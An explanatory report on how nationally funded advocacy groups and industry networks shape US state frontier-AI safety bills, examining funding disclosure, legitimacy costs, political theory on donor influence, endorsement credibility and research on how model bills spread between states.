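# Nationally funded advocacy for state AI bills and its legitimacy costs

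## State AI bills, the groups behind them and the meaning of legitimacy costs

State legislatures make much of U.S. law on artificial intelligence, and national advocacy groups write, promote and oppose many of the bills. Early in 2026, the nonprofit Encode AI paid for a poll of Utah voters on HB 286, an AI safety bill, and then for mass text messages that cited the poll and urged people to press their representatives to pass the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Encode AI (2025) listed a Washington, D.C., address in a federal lobbying report.

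An outside group is an advocacy organisation that is based, or gets most of its money, outside the state where it lobbies. In Utah, Encode and several of the bill's opponents were outside groups. Each side in these fights describes the other as outsiders working for billionaires. This charge can badly hurt a group even if it is exaggerated, or do no harm even if it is true, so its accuracy and its effect need separate evidence.

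### How a bill passes, and why legislators use outside drafts

A bill first needs a legislator to introduce it. The chamber's leaders then send it to a committee, which may hear witnesses, rewrite the text, vote on it or take no action before the session ends. A bill that leaves committee needs a majority on the floor. The second chamber then repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one, and the governor signs or vetoes the result. Opponents need to win at only one of these steps, which Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* describes as a built-in advantage for industry lobbies. Most bills on any subject fail, so an AI bill's failure is weak evidence about its backers' standing.

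California's legislature sits for most of the year, while Utah's regular session lasts 45 days and Nebraska's lasts 60 legislative days in even-numbered years. Most members in Utah and Nebraska hold other jobs and have little or no policy staff. A central drafting office turns their ideas into legal text, but someone still has to supply the ideas, such as which companies a rule should cover or what counts as a serious incident. The number of AI bills has also grown. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite counts by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025.

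A ready-made text saves such a legislator weeks. A text that an organisation writes for introduction in several states is called a model bill. Industry lobbyists used this method after California passed a data privacy law in 2018. They helped write an alternative, and more than a dozen states passed versions of it, Pluribus News reported. In California, an organisation can also propose a bill openly and back it as its formal sponsor, while the legislator who introduces the bill is called its author.

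### What a frontier AI safety bill requires

The bills discussed here mostly concern frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. Frontier AI safety bills require the developers of these models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and generally do not apply to ordinary businesses that use chatbots.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has served as the template. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe the threshold for catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within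 15 days, and large ones face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed her state's counterpart, the RAISE Act, on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law almost exactly.

Legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah then introduced similar bills. The Massachusetts bill reproduces the California text. Four others, including Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, also require developers to publish a child-safety plan, and bills in Illinois and Michigan would make developers hire an outside auditor. These differences make it harder to judge how legislators respond to a bill's backers, because a legislator may oppose the auditor requirement or support the child-safety plan without considering who sent the draft.

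### What each kind of organisation must disclose

The names of the legal forms come from the US tax code and election law. The forms differ mainly in how much political activity they allow and how much of the money the public can see.

| Legal form | Lobbying on bills | Work in elections | What the public learns about donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | A limited part of its activity | None for or against candidates | Annual tax return (Form 990) with totals, no donor names |
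| 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofit | No limit, if it serves the group's mission | Allowed, if it is not the main activity | The same return, no donor names |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates | Donor names, in filings to the Federal Election Commission |
| Section 527 committee for state races | Not its purpose | State and local candidates | Donor names, in filings to the tax authority or the state |

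Gifts to a charity are tax-deductible, and gifts to the other three are not. Advocacy nonprofits can come close to electioneering without the disclosure that goes with it. According to NOTUS, they may run advertisements that name a candidate and judge that candidate's record on AI, and as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", they need only tell the tax authority once a year how much they raised. Such a nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which must name the nonprofit as its donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit.

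### The groups behind the bills

Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation under Sneha Revanur, who still leads it. Its known backers are foundations. Revanur said in 2023 that most of the money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In 2024 tax documents, the Washington Examiner found grants of $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the Omidyar group, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Encode also started a political committee in California in July 2025. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) put the committee's funds at about $120,000, mostly from individuals.

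The Secure AI Project, Encode's usual partner in Republican states, does not publish its donors. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) bases its case for a link to the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz on staff members' past jobs. Nick Beckstead, who runs the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main giving vehicle, and the project's policy director also worked there. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a leading funder of AI safety work and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. These past jobs are a fair reason to ask who funds the project, but they do not establish that Coefficient Giving does.

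The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a San Francisco advocacy nonprofit. Its Form 990 for 2024, which Siviq reproduces, reports revenue of $3.58 million, up from about $719,000 the year before. The fund spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists, a fifth of its expenses, and listed among its activities its co-sponsorship of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. It reported four employees, two voting board members, no membership and no local chapters. The public copy omits the donors' names. Its affiliated charity, the Center for AI Safety, took in $10.2 million in the same year, according to Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

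Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit in Washington, grew even faster, from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. The grant database Impala lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as its main supporter, but it also lists $16.8 million in gifts alongside yearly revenue of about $500,000. The funder's name is worth checking, but the amount is unusable as it stands. The Future of Life Institute, an older charity that campaigns for AI regulation, got much of its wealth from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum.

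Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit, handles the largest sums on this side. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter the industry's election spending. At the end of June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given $20 million of that. Three weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and said that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. No other donor to the nonprofit is public, so the source of about $60 million of the June total is unknown.

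Three super PACs belong to this network, and most of their money comes from the nonprofit Public First Action. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, tracks their federal filings up to 30 September in *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. Excluding transfers between the committees, the super PACs received about $30 million, roughly $24 million of it from Public First Action. Under Anthropic's terms, the company's own gifts cannot lawfully be part of that $24 million, so unnamed donors supplied about four-fifths of the super PACs' funds. The individuals who gave directly are mostly Anthropic staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Both the industry and Transformer have criticized this arrangement, the latter in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

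### The groups against most state rules

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, an approach lawyers call preemption. Its donors are public, and four people supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million its super PACs had reported by early December 2026, based on figures in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

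The network itself has claimed a higher total, saying in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid pledges may explain part of the difference, and so may money raised by Build American AI, the network's advocacy nonprofit. Build American AI runs issue campaigns and what it presents as grassroots organising, and it need not name its donors. The industry's network has therefore been the more open of the two about its donors only in its super PACs, because its nonprofit is as opaque as Public First Action.

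Meta, the owner of Facebook, lists two Section 527 committees on its political engagement page, one for California and one national, for electing state candidates who share its priorities. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports, citing the New York Times, that there are two more, one for each party, and a combined budget of $65 million. The Republican-facing committee, the Forge the Future Project, reported $2.75 million in contributions for the first three months of 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*.

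Two other organisations lobby on the bills themselves. NetChoice, a trade association with a libertarian outlook, often sues to block state technology laws and has told reporters that its member companies do not vote on its positions. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for start-ups, formed in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Meta seems to have an advantage that money alone does not explain. The California company can reach state legislators through organizations they have known for years. Its memberships include NetChoice; TechNet, a national association with lobbyists in all 50 states; the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce; the Utah Taxpayers Association; a county chamber of commerce in Nebraska; and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most AI safety groups are too new to have such ties, so they hire people who do. In Utah,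 the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the state House as a lobbyist.

Critics do not always group these funders the way the funders group themselves. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter campaign finance rules, counts Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz in a total of more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave ahead of the 2026 elections. To a voter who groups them this way, Anthropic's support for regulation looks like another case of the industry trying to choose its own rules.

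### Legitimacy and what it costs to lack it

Discussions of legitimacy usually start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of it as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of a community. Because legitimacy in this sense depends on perception, an organisation can keep it after breaking a norm if nobody notices, or lose it without having broken one. Suchman also identified three grounds on which people grant legitimacy: the organisation serves their interests, they approve of it morally, or they take its presence for granted. In most capitols, people take the state chamber of commerce for granted, but not Encode.

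In state lawmaking, legitimacy is the belief of legislators or the public that a group has a rightful part in making a state's laws. A legitimacy cost is the support, access or trust that a group or bill loses because of who is behind it rather than what the bill says. If a senator votes against HB 286 because she thinks safety plans would burden companies, the lost vote is not a legitimacy cost, even if she also mentions Washington lobbyists in her speech.

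The legitimacy cost of outside backing also has to be weighed against its benefits. Without its outside supporters, the Utah bill would have had no commissioned poll or text campaign, and perhaps a weaker draft. If outside money loses a bill five votes but wins it eight, an observer who sees only the attacks will count only the five lost votes. The fair comparison is between the bill as it was and the bill as it would have been without those backers. Nobody observes the second, so the question calls for several kinds of evidence.

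### Five ways the cost could arise

Voters may discount a campaign's message because of who funds it. People who know little about a bill often judge it by who is speaking or paying, information that political scientists call a source cue. The kind of poll that advocacy groups release cannot show whether this happens. The Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported HB 286, but that poll measured reactions to a description of the bill. To measure the legitimacy cost, a researcher would give everyone the same description, tell a random half who is paying for the campaign, and compare the answers. The researcher should also run the test with Meta or Andreessen Horowitz as the funder, because a penalty that applies equally to every rich sponsor gives neither side an advantage.

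Legislators may discount advice from nationally funded groups. They know more than voters about who is lobbying them, and they can refuse a meeting or decline to carry a bill without leaving any public trace. Researchers can detect some of this through experiments, for instance by sending the same briefing to many offices under in-state and out-of-state letterheads and counting the replies. Interviews help too, though the groups' own accounts deserve caution. The Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that elected officials come to it with an interest in supporting AI safety legislation. If the officials confirmed this, it would suggest some trust. If an outside group must hire a former legislative speaker to get the hearing that a local group gets free, the fee is also part of the legitimacy cost.

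Opponents may gain a line of attack. This is the easiest kind of legitimacy cost to document and to overrate, because attacks are easy to make and may have no effect. Evidence of an effect would be a later change, such as a co-sponsor withdrawing, a committee changing its vote, or a legislator who had supported the text citing its backers as the reason for dropping that support. The order of events also matters. In Utah, the White House had already called HB 286 "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda when the Washington Examiner published what it described as the first report on the groups' role. The White House's objection, as quoted, concerned policy, and it is an alternative explanation for any trouble the bill met.

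Legislatures may restrict the funding itself by banning certain gifts, requiring advocacy nonprofits to name their donors, or tightening lobbyist registration. These restrictions are unusually well documented because a statute has a text, a date and a debate, but the legislators' motive still has to be shown. A law is direct evidence of a reaction to AI groups if its supporters named those groups in committee, while a general disclosure law that happens to cover them is weak evidence. Such laws can also affect the side that asked for them. A rule that made Public First Action reveal its donors would also apply to Build American AI.

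Finally, allied groups and bill authors may suffer by association. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who introduced HB 286, had accepted $10,000 from Encode shortly before and was running for the state senate, so damage to the group's reputation could hurt him too. Campaigners on the other side have tried to produce the same effect deliberately. In *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT, which organises a ChatGPT boycott, asks politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's money and says openly that it wants to make the super PAC toxic. Evidence of harm by association would include bill authors losing endorsements, donors or primaries when similar colleagues do not, or local organisations taking their names off a coalition letter after learning who else has signed.

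## Political theory on whether donor-funded advocacy is legitimate

People who attack Encode or Leading the Future for their funding usually make two complaints at once. The fairness complaint is that rich outsiders should not have so much influence over a state's laws, even when their advice is good. The reliability complaint is that groups funded by a billionaire give worse advice. Either can be right without the other. The fairness complaint would still apply if a donor in San Francisco paid for a flawless bill, whereas only the reliability complaint would apply if a thousand Utah residents paid for a misleading briefing.

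### Influence that no election checks

*Just Giving* (2018), by the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, contains the best-known version of the fairness complaint. Reich told Carver (2020), in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, that philanthropy lets the rich turn private money into public influence, which conflicts with the ordinary expectation that citizens share equally in political affairs. Foundations also don't answer to voters, who can remove a governor, or to customers, who can desert a company.

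Reich also objects that taxpayers subsidize donors. When a donor in the top bracket gives to a charity, the income tax deduction covers 37% of the gift, so the richest donors get the most help promoting their views. He would replace the deduction with an equal credit for everyone, perhaps $1,000. His objection applies only to AI money given to charities such as the Center for AI Safety, not to the larger sums given to advocacy nonprofits and super PACs.

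Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, makes a related case in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) without assuming that donors are selfish or that their gifts do no good. Her main example, which she described to Wisehart (2022, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*), is the Gates Foundation's offer to fund states applying for federal education grants if they could show they shared its priorities for school reform. The foundation's preferences helped set public policy, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials presumably wanted more money for schools. Reckhow (2023), in a review also titled *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, reports her view that the wealthy don't need to corrupt a political process they can bypass.

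Lobbying for a bill bypasses less of the democratic process. HB 286 still needed the votes of Utah's elected legislators, so its backers could influence the agenda and the draft but could not decide whether it passed. However, the legislature meets for 45 days with little staff, so whoever controls the draft has considerable influence.

Saunders-Hastings also accuses donors of paternalism, meaning that they influence people for their own good while treating their judgement as inferior. That charge fits AI safety bills poorly, because a donor who fears an AI catastrophe wants to protect himself as well as everyone else, and the bills put duties on developers, not on the public. She thinks a single rich donor is more worrying than many small ones, because he can attach conditions to a gift and check that the recipient keeps them. But small donors can also exercise control at other people's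 expense if they are not the people the decision affects. By that test, raising money in $20 donations from a national mailing list would not make a group local.

Defenders of big giving reject the standard of equality behind these arguments. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a reply from a donors' association, Reich wants an "equal opportunity for political influence" as well as equal treatment under the law. Newspaper owners and celebrities would fail that standard too. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) makes a similar point through a parody that applies Reich's charges to authors, whose books are also a lasting and unaccountable exercise of power. The parody is effective against the idea that all unelected influence is illegitimate, but less so against concentrated philanthropy, in which one or a few donors supply most of the money for a cause. Unlike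 an author, who has to persuade readers, a donor can pay for lobbyists, polls and text messages before persuading anyone.

### Whether a state's laws belong to its residents

Calling donors "outsiders" adds an objection to where they live, which a court case from Alaska tested. The state barred candidates from accepting more than $3,000 a year in total from people who lived elsewhere, and this stopped a man named Thompson from giving $100 to his brother-in-law's campaign for the state House. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit struck down the cap in *Thompson v. Hebdon* (2018), over a dissent by Chief Judge Thomas.

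Thomas reasoned that a state may refuse nonresidents a vote however much its decisions affect them, so it may also limit their campaign contributions, which are likewise meant to decide elections. Otherwise, he wrote, outside money puts "an obstacle between the people and their representatives". He added that influence is cheaper to buy in Alaska because its senate is small and ten votes there can stop a bill. He also cited a bribery scandal that had implicated a tenth of the state's legislators. But VECO, the company that paid the bribes, was based in Anchorage, so the scandal is weak evidence that money from other states corrupts more.

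The majority called Alaska's interest in self-governance a new name for limiting donors' influence and access, which the Supreme Court no longer accepts as a reason to restrict contributions. It also saw no proof that $500 from a nonresident corrupts more than $500 from a resident. State of Elections (2021) reports that the Supreme Court later sent back another part of the case but did not consider the ruling on nonresidents. Thomas held to his view in the Ninth Circuit's *Thompson v. Hebdon* (2021). But the First Amendment determines only what a state may forbid, and residents can reasonably resent some of what it protects.

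John Paul Stevens, a retired Supreme Court justice, complained that a donor who gave across state lines was "picking other people's congressmen". Pettys (2014), in *Campaign Finance, Federalism, and the Case of the Long-Armed Donor*, replied that Stevens himself had once written that members of Congress represent the whole nation. That reply does not apply to state bills, since a Nebraska state senator does not represent Californians.

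Pettys's other arguments do apply here. Americans move between states, and a law in one state can serve as a working example in a national debate. Voters can also hear outsiders and judge them for themselves, as long as they can find out who is paying. *Our Campaign Finance Nationalism* explains that US law bars foreign nationals, but not Americans from other states, from spending on state elections. The working-example argument may not please residents, however, because a Utahn who learns that national donors want her state's law as a precedent may conclude that they care little about Utah.

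Philosophers have found it hard to say why it should matter where a donor lives. Bengtson and Timmer (2026), in *Politics and Foreign Donations*, compare Bob, a billionaire who funds a campaign in his own country, with Betsy, who funds one abroad, and look for a principle that condemns only Betsy. Limiting influence to people whose interests a law affects would not exclude all foreign donors, because laws affect people across borders. Limiting it to people subject to the law would not either, because a billionaire who does business abroad is subject to foreign law. Residence does not separate the two cases either, because a Copenhagen resident's gift to a party in Aarhus's city election is domestic even though the donor cannot vote there. Bengtson and Timmer conclude that if large gifts from abroad are wrong, they are wrong for the same reasons as large gifts at home.

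This argument applies well to frontier AI bills. A Utah law would bind developers based mostly in California, so Meta can claim a say. The disasters it addresses could kill people anywhere, so Encode's donors can claim one too. A critic who objects to these donors but not to a rich local donor needs some further reason. Bengtson and Timmer leave room for one by allowing that foreign donors may on average know less about a place or be harder to hold to account. They treat these as differences of degree rather than a special kind of wrong, but such differences may be enough to matter to a legislator deciding whom to trust.

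### What donors can add

The case for donor funding begins with the difficulty of organising the public to lobby for itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A developer facing a $1 million penalty will hire a lobbyist, but millions of people who would each gain a slightly lower risk of catastrophe will not, because each can leave the expense to the others.

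Reich accepts part of this. He defends a role for foundations in what he calls discovery, which means paying for long-term experiments that elected officials and competitive companies tend to neglect. Research on risks that may be years away fits that role well, but a campaign to pass a law fits it less well because a law binds people who never agreed to the experiment.

Donors can also act as a countervailing power to richer lobbies. Reich told Carver that someone who made a fortune in business could in theory use it against corporate power, but that this is unlikely to happen often. AI is a partial exception, since Pierre Omidyar, who made his fortune at eBay, and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his at Facebook, have both funded groups that want to regulate technology companies.

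It is less clear how far these donors are outspent. On the announced and reported totals, Leading the Future and Meta together have between two and three times as much money as Public First Action, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage. Anthropic's gifts also complicate the comparison, because they make a large developer a main funder of the side that is supposed to check developers.

Countervailing money also addresses only half of the fairness complaint. If safety donors matched the industry's spending, legislators would hear both sides, but Utah's residents would have no more say than before. Saunders-Hastings concedes that real governments often disregard people's interests too. The fair comparison is therefore with a legislature that the industry already lobbies.

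The third benefit is expertise, and its value depends on whether the reliability complaint holds. A part-time legislator gains from a specialist's draft only if she has some reason to think the specialist's judgement serves her constituents.

### Learning from an interested speaker

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when such trust makes sense in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the basic model. A listener chooses between a proposal and the status quo, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that the proposal is better or worse. She does not know whether the proposal is better, whether the speaker shares her interests, or whether he knows the answer. The probability that he shares her interests is *c*, and the probability that he knows the answer is *k*.

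When each responds sensibly to the other, an informed speaker tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if he does not. She should act on his word only if *c* is above one half and *k* is above zero. If the speaker certainly knows the answer, he praises a good proposal with probability *c* and a bad one with probability 1 − *c*. When *c* is one half, these probabilities are equal, so she learns nothing from his praise.

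Outside pressures can make a speaker credible even when speaker and listener don't share interests. Lupia and McCubbins list three: a chance that someone will check the claim, a penalty for lying, and a visible cost of speaking. They tested this by paying people to predict coin tosses with the help of an adviser, who in some rounds earned money when the prediction was wrong. People could learn even from an adviser whose interests might conflict with theirs, as long as the penalty for lying was high enough or checking was likely enough.

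Some of these pressures exist in statehouses. Opposing lobbyists check each other's claims, and a lobbyist who deceives a committee chair may not get another meeting. Heavy spending shows that the donor cares about the result, but not that the bill is good.

In the model, persuasion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker's interests and knowledge, but she learns the truth only if those beliefs are correct. Hidden funding matters because a campaign that looks local may raise *c* in voters' minds without any change in whose interests it serves. But accurate endorsements can help people who know little. When Californians voted on five competing insurance measures, after campaigns that cost over $80 million, Lupia's exit poll suggested that poorly informed voters who knew about the endorsements could vote much as well-informed ones did.

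### How much an endorsement should count

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Suppose a legislator has no idea whether a bill is good, so she starts at 0.5. A selective group endorses 90% of good bills and 30% of bad ones. After it endorses this bill, the probability that the bill is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

An eager group endorses 90% of good bills and 80% of bad ones. If half of all bills are good, the probability that a bill it endorses is good is 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.53. Both groups are equally likely to back a good bill, so the difference comes entirely from how often they back bad ones.

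| The group | Endorses good bills | Endorses bad bills | Belief after it endorses | Belief after it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Eager | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Equally likely to be either | 90% | 55% | 0.62 | 0.18 |

A legislator learns far more from the refusals of a group that readily endorses AI bills than from its endorsements. Similarly, she learns little when a trade association that opposes nearly every AI bill opposes another one, but she learns something if it drops its opposition.

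The table's last row shows the effect of secrecy. A legislator who cannot tell whether a group is selective or eager has to average the two, so a selective group's endorsement moves her to 0.62 instead of 0.75. Public First Action and Build American AI both leave legislators and voters with this kind of uncertainty, since neither names all its donors.

### What a donor's identity adds

A donor's name is relevant to these rates only for what it suggests about his motives and knowledge. Financial motives are the easiest to interpret. An investor in AI start-ups loses money from good and bad regulation alike, so his opposition to a rule is little evidence of whether it is good or bad. A developer that supports a safety rule may believe in it, or may expect its rivals to find it harder to meet. The developer's support is stronger evidence that the rule is good when the rule would cost the developer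 more than its rivals.

Endorsements from donors with strong convictions are harder for a legislator to interpret. A donor who thinks AI could end civilisation may have no money at stake and may know the subject well, but he will accept drawbacks that a legislator with milder fears would not, so he will endorse some bills that are bad by her standards. Living elsewhere limits a donor's knowledge of local schools or hospitals more than his knowledge of frontier models.

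Concentrated funding matters most when a legislator counts endorsements. If three selective groups reach their views independently, their joint endorsement raises her confidence in the bill from 0.5 to 0.96. If one donor decides for all three, they in effect provide one endorsement, and her confidence should rise only to 0.75. Shared funding alone does not establish that the donor decides, because a foundation may give to groups that already agree. Likewise, Meta's membership in several associations that lobby on the same bills does not by itself establish that Meta decides their positions.

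A group's record, including the bills it declined to support and the forecasts it got wrong, is better evidence of its reliability than who funds it. Once a legislator has that record, the donor's name should affect her judgment much less.

### Whether discounting by source is a fallacy

Groups that face questions about their funding often reply that a bill should be judged on its merits, and that it is a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin. The reply is right about arguments that a legislator can check. If a lobbyist points out that a bill's definition of a serious incident would miss most cyberattacks, the legislator can read the definition, and it makes no difference who pays the lobbyist. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), for instance, attacks the Silicon Valley elite's reasons for embracing that philosophy. Even if the attack is correct, it does not show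 that a particular reporting rule is bad.

The reply fails when the lobbyist is asking for trust. If he assures a legislator that the rule will cost developers little, and she has no time to check, his incentives are part of the evidence. Most votes are closer to this case, since most legislators, according to Lupia, rely on shortcuts for most bills. A legislator who gives less weight to such assurances imposes a legitimacy cost on the group, but she is not making a mistake.

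Discounting an endorsement for bias can bring the legislator's estimate that a bill is good back towards the 0.5 she started with, but not below it unless she believes the group backs a larger share of bad bills than of good ones. An endorsement from a group that backs 60% of good bills and 80% of bad ones would lower her estimate to 0.43. So a legislator who drops a bill she already favoured because a billionaire paid for the draft is either making a much stronger accusation than bias or making the fairness complaint.

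## Bill texts and adoption records: how model bills spread between states

Legislators who distrust a lobbyist rarely say so on the record. But researchers can compare bill texts and adoption dates across states to work out who used an outside organisation's draft and whether such bills pass less often than others.

### Why states adopt each other's laws

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one state to others policy diffusion. Jack Walker began its modern study in 1969 by tracing 88 programmes through the states. He found that large, rich states tended to act first and that the rest watched leaders in their own region. In 2008 Charles Shipan and Craig Volden used antismoking rules in 675 American cities to separate four mechanisms. A city may learn from results elsewhere, compete with its neighbours for business, imitate a larger city to resemble it, or act because a higher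 level of government forces it to.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes how activists, officials and businesspeople who work in several states at once carry ideas between them. It also describes partisan mimicry, in which Democratic states imitate each other on subjects such as gun control and Republican states on subjects such as voter identification.

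Learning from other states' results can explain little of the spread of AI safety bills so far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and legislators elsewhere were introducing similar bills before anyone could judge its results. Competition would, if anything, discourage such bills, since a state that wants technology investment has a reason to regulate less than California. The remaining explanations are imitation and organised promotion, in which a group takes the same text to legislatures in different states.

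### How researchers detect a copied bill

Most research on how policies spread between states records only whether and when a state adopted a policy. That isn't enough to tell whether Oklahoma's legislators took a law from Florida or from a lobby group, so some researchers study the wording of the bills.

One common measure, cosine similarity, treats each bill as a list of word counts. The researcher multiplies the two bills' counts for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

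similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …) ÷ (√(A₁² + A₂² + …) × √(B₁² + B₂² + …))

Suppose one bill uses "developer" twice, "plan" once and "report" once, and another uses "developer" twice, "plan" once and "report" not at all. The products of the matching word counts add up to 5, and the lengths of the two count vectors are √6 and √5, so the score is 5 ÷ 5.48, or 0.91. Bills with identical counts score 1, and bills with no words in common score 0.

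This measure ignores word order, so "the state may sue the developer" and "the developer may sue the state" score a perfect 1. Any two bills on the same subject also score fairly high because they share its vocabulary. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking pairs of bills than for deciding whether one bill was copied from another.

*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019) used a stricter method, string matching. USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared model bills with nearly a million pieces of legislation, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. According to the Center, the software scored a pair of texts only if they shared a keyword and a run of at least six words. It gave each pair up to 100 points, based on the longest shared run and the number of shorter ones. The journalists counted a bill as copied if it scored 80 or more. They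 thought another 10,000 or so bills below that line were probably copies too, and the method would have missed bills that kept a model's idea but changed its wording.

A third method uses software trained on examples that people have labelled. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used it to find bills that shared either the language or the concept of a model bill. This method catches more disguised borrowing, but it may also flag bills whose ideas are common rather than borrowed.

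### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

Most of this research concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. About 2,000 state legislators, mostly Republicans, and several hundred companies are members. Committees of legislators and company representatives write model bills, which legislators then introduce in their own states. Legislators pay $50 a year and companies have paid $7,000 to $25,000, so nearly all of the money is corporate.

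In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) compared an internal ALEC list of 231 state laws based on its proposals in 1995 with a survey of legislators from the same year. States passed more ALEC bills when their legislators spent less of their time on policy, had less money for staff, and were more conservative. His statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most. Utah was among the ten states with the most ALEC laws, and California was near the bottom.

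He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states, including Utah. Just over half had put their names to at least one ALEC bill. The model predicted that ALEC texts would make up 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators who led no committee, against 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% against 10%. Among the most liberal, leadership posts made no clear difference.

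Hertel-Fernandez explains these results with a theory by the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, who argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon Republican whose staff consisted of his wife and a part-time aide, said he valued ALEC for this kind of help. On this theory, an outside group can get a bill introduced without winning over any sceptics, so a long list of sponsors is weak evidence that legislators in general trust the group.

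The evidence covers a single year, relies on ALEC's own list, and cannot show what the same legislators would have done with more staff. Hertel-Fernandez checked the list against the laws of ten states and matched nearly all of it. But in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, Jansa and Garrett (2015) report that another researcher, Mary Kroeger, found more use of ALEC bills among experienced and well-resourced legislators. The studies agree that conservatives use the bills more, but it is less certain whether legislators borrow them because they lack help.

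ALEC also has an advantage over AI safety groups because the legislators who promote its bills are its members. In an interview for *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, Hertel-Fernandez said progressive groups had failed to match ALEC because they supplied bills without building relationships. That suggests a newcomer such as Encode would struggle to get legislators' attention even if nobody objected to its donors.

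### Interest groups as the source of the text

Legislators who copy a law could be learning from another state rather than copying an interest group. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, tested this on two policies, limits on insurance coverage for abortion and wider rights to use force in self-defence. They linked each state's law to the earlier law or model bill it most resembled. An interest group was at the centre of both networks, Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, for the insurance limits and ALEC for the self-defence laws. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law had a similarity score of 0.948 with ALEC's model.

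They chose two policies that interest groups were known to have promoted, so the result shows that a group can become the main source, not that one usually does. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied a wider set of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies, half of which had a model bill behind them. They scored each new law's similarity to the closest earlier one on a 100-point scale. A law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would on average score about 21 points lower than one in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. With a second measure of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Staff funding seemed to explain the gap, but that result was not statistically significant in a model better suited to the data.

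*Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) found that legislatures with few resources rewrite complex policies about as much as well-resourced ones do. Frontier AI bills are complex, so this finding suggests that Utah and Nebraska would rewrite them even though their legislators are part-time. Legislators in both states did so by adding child-safety plans.

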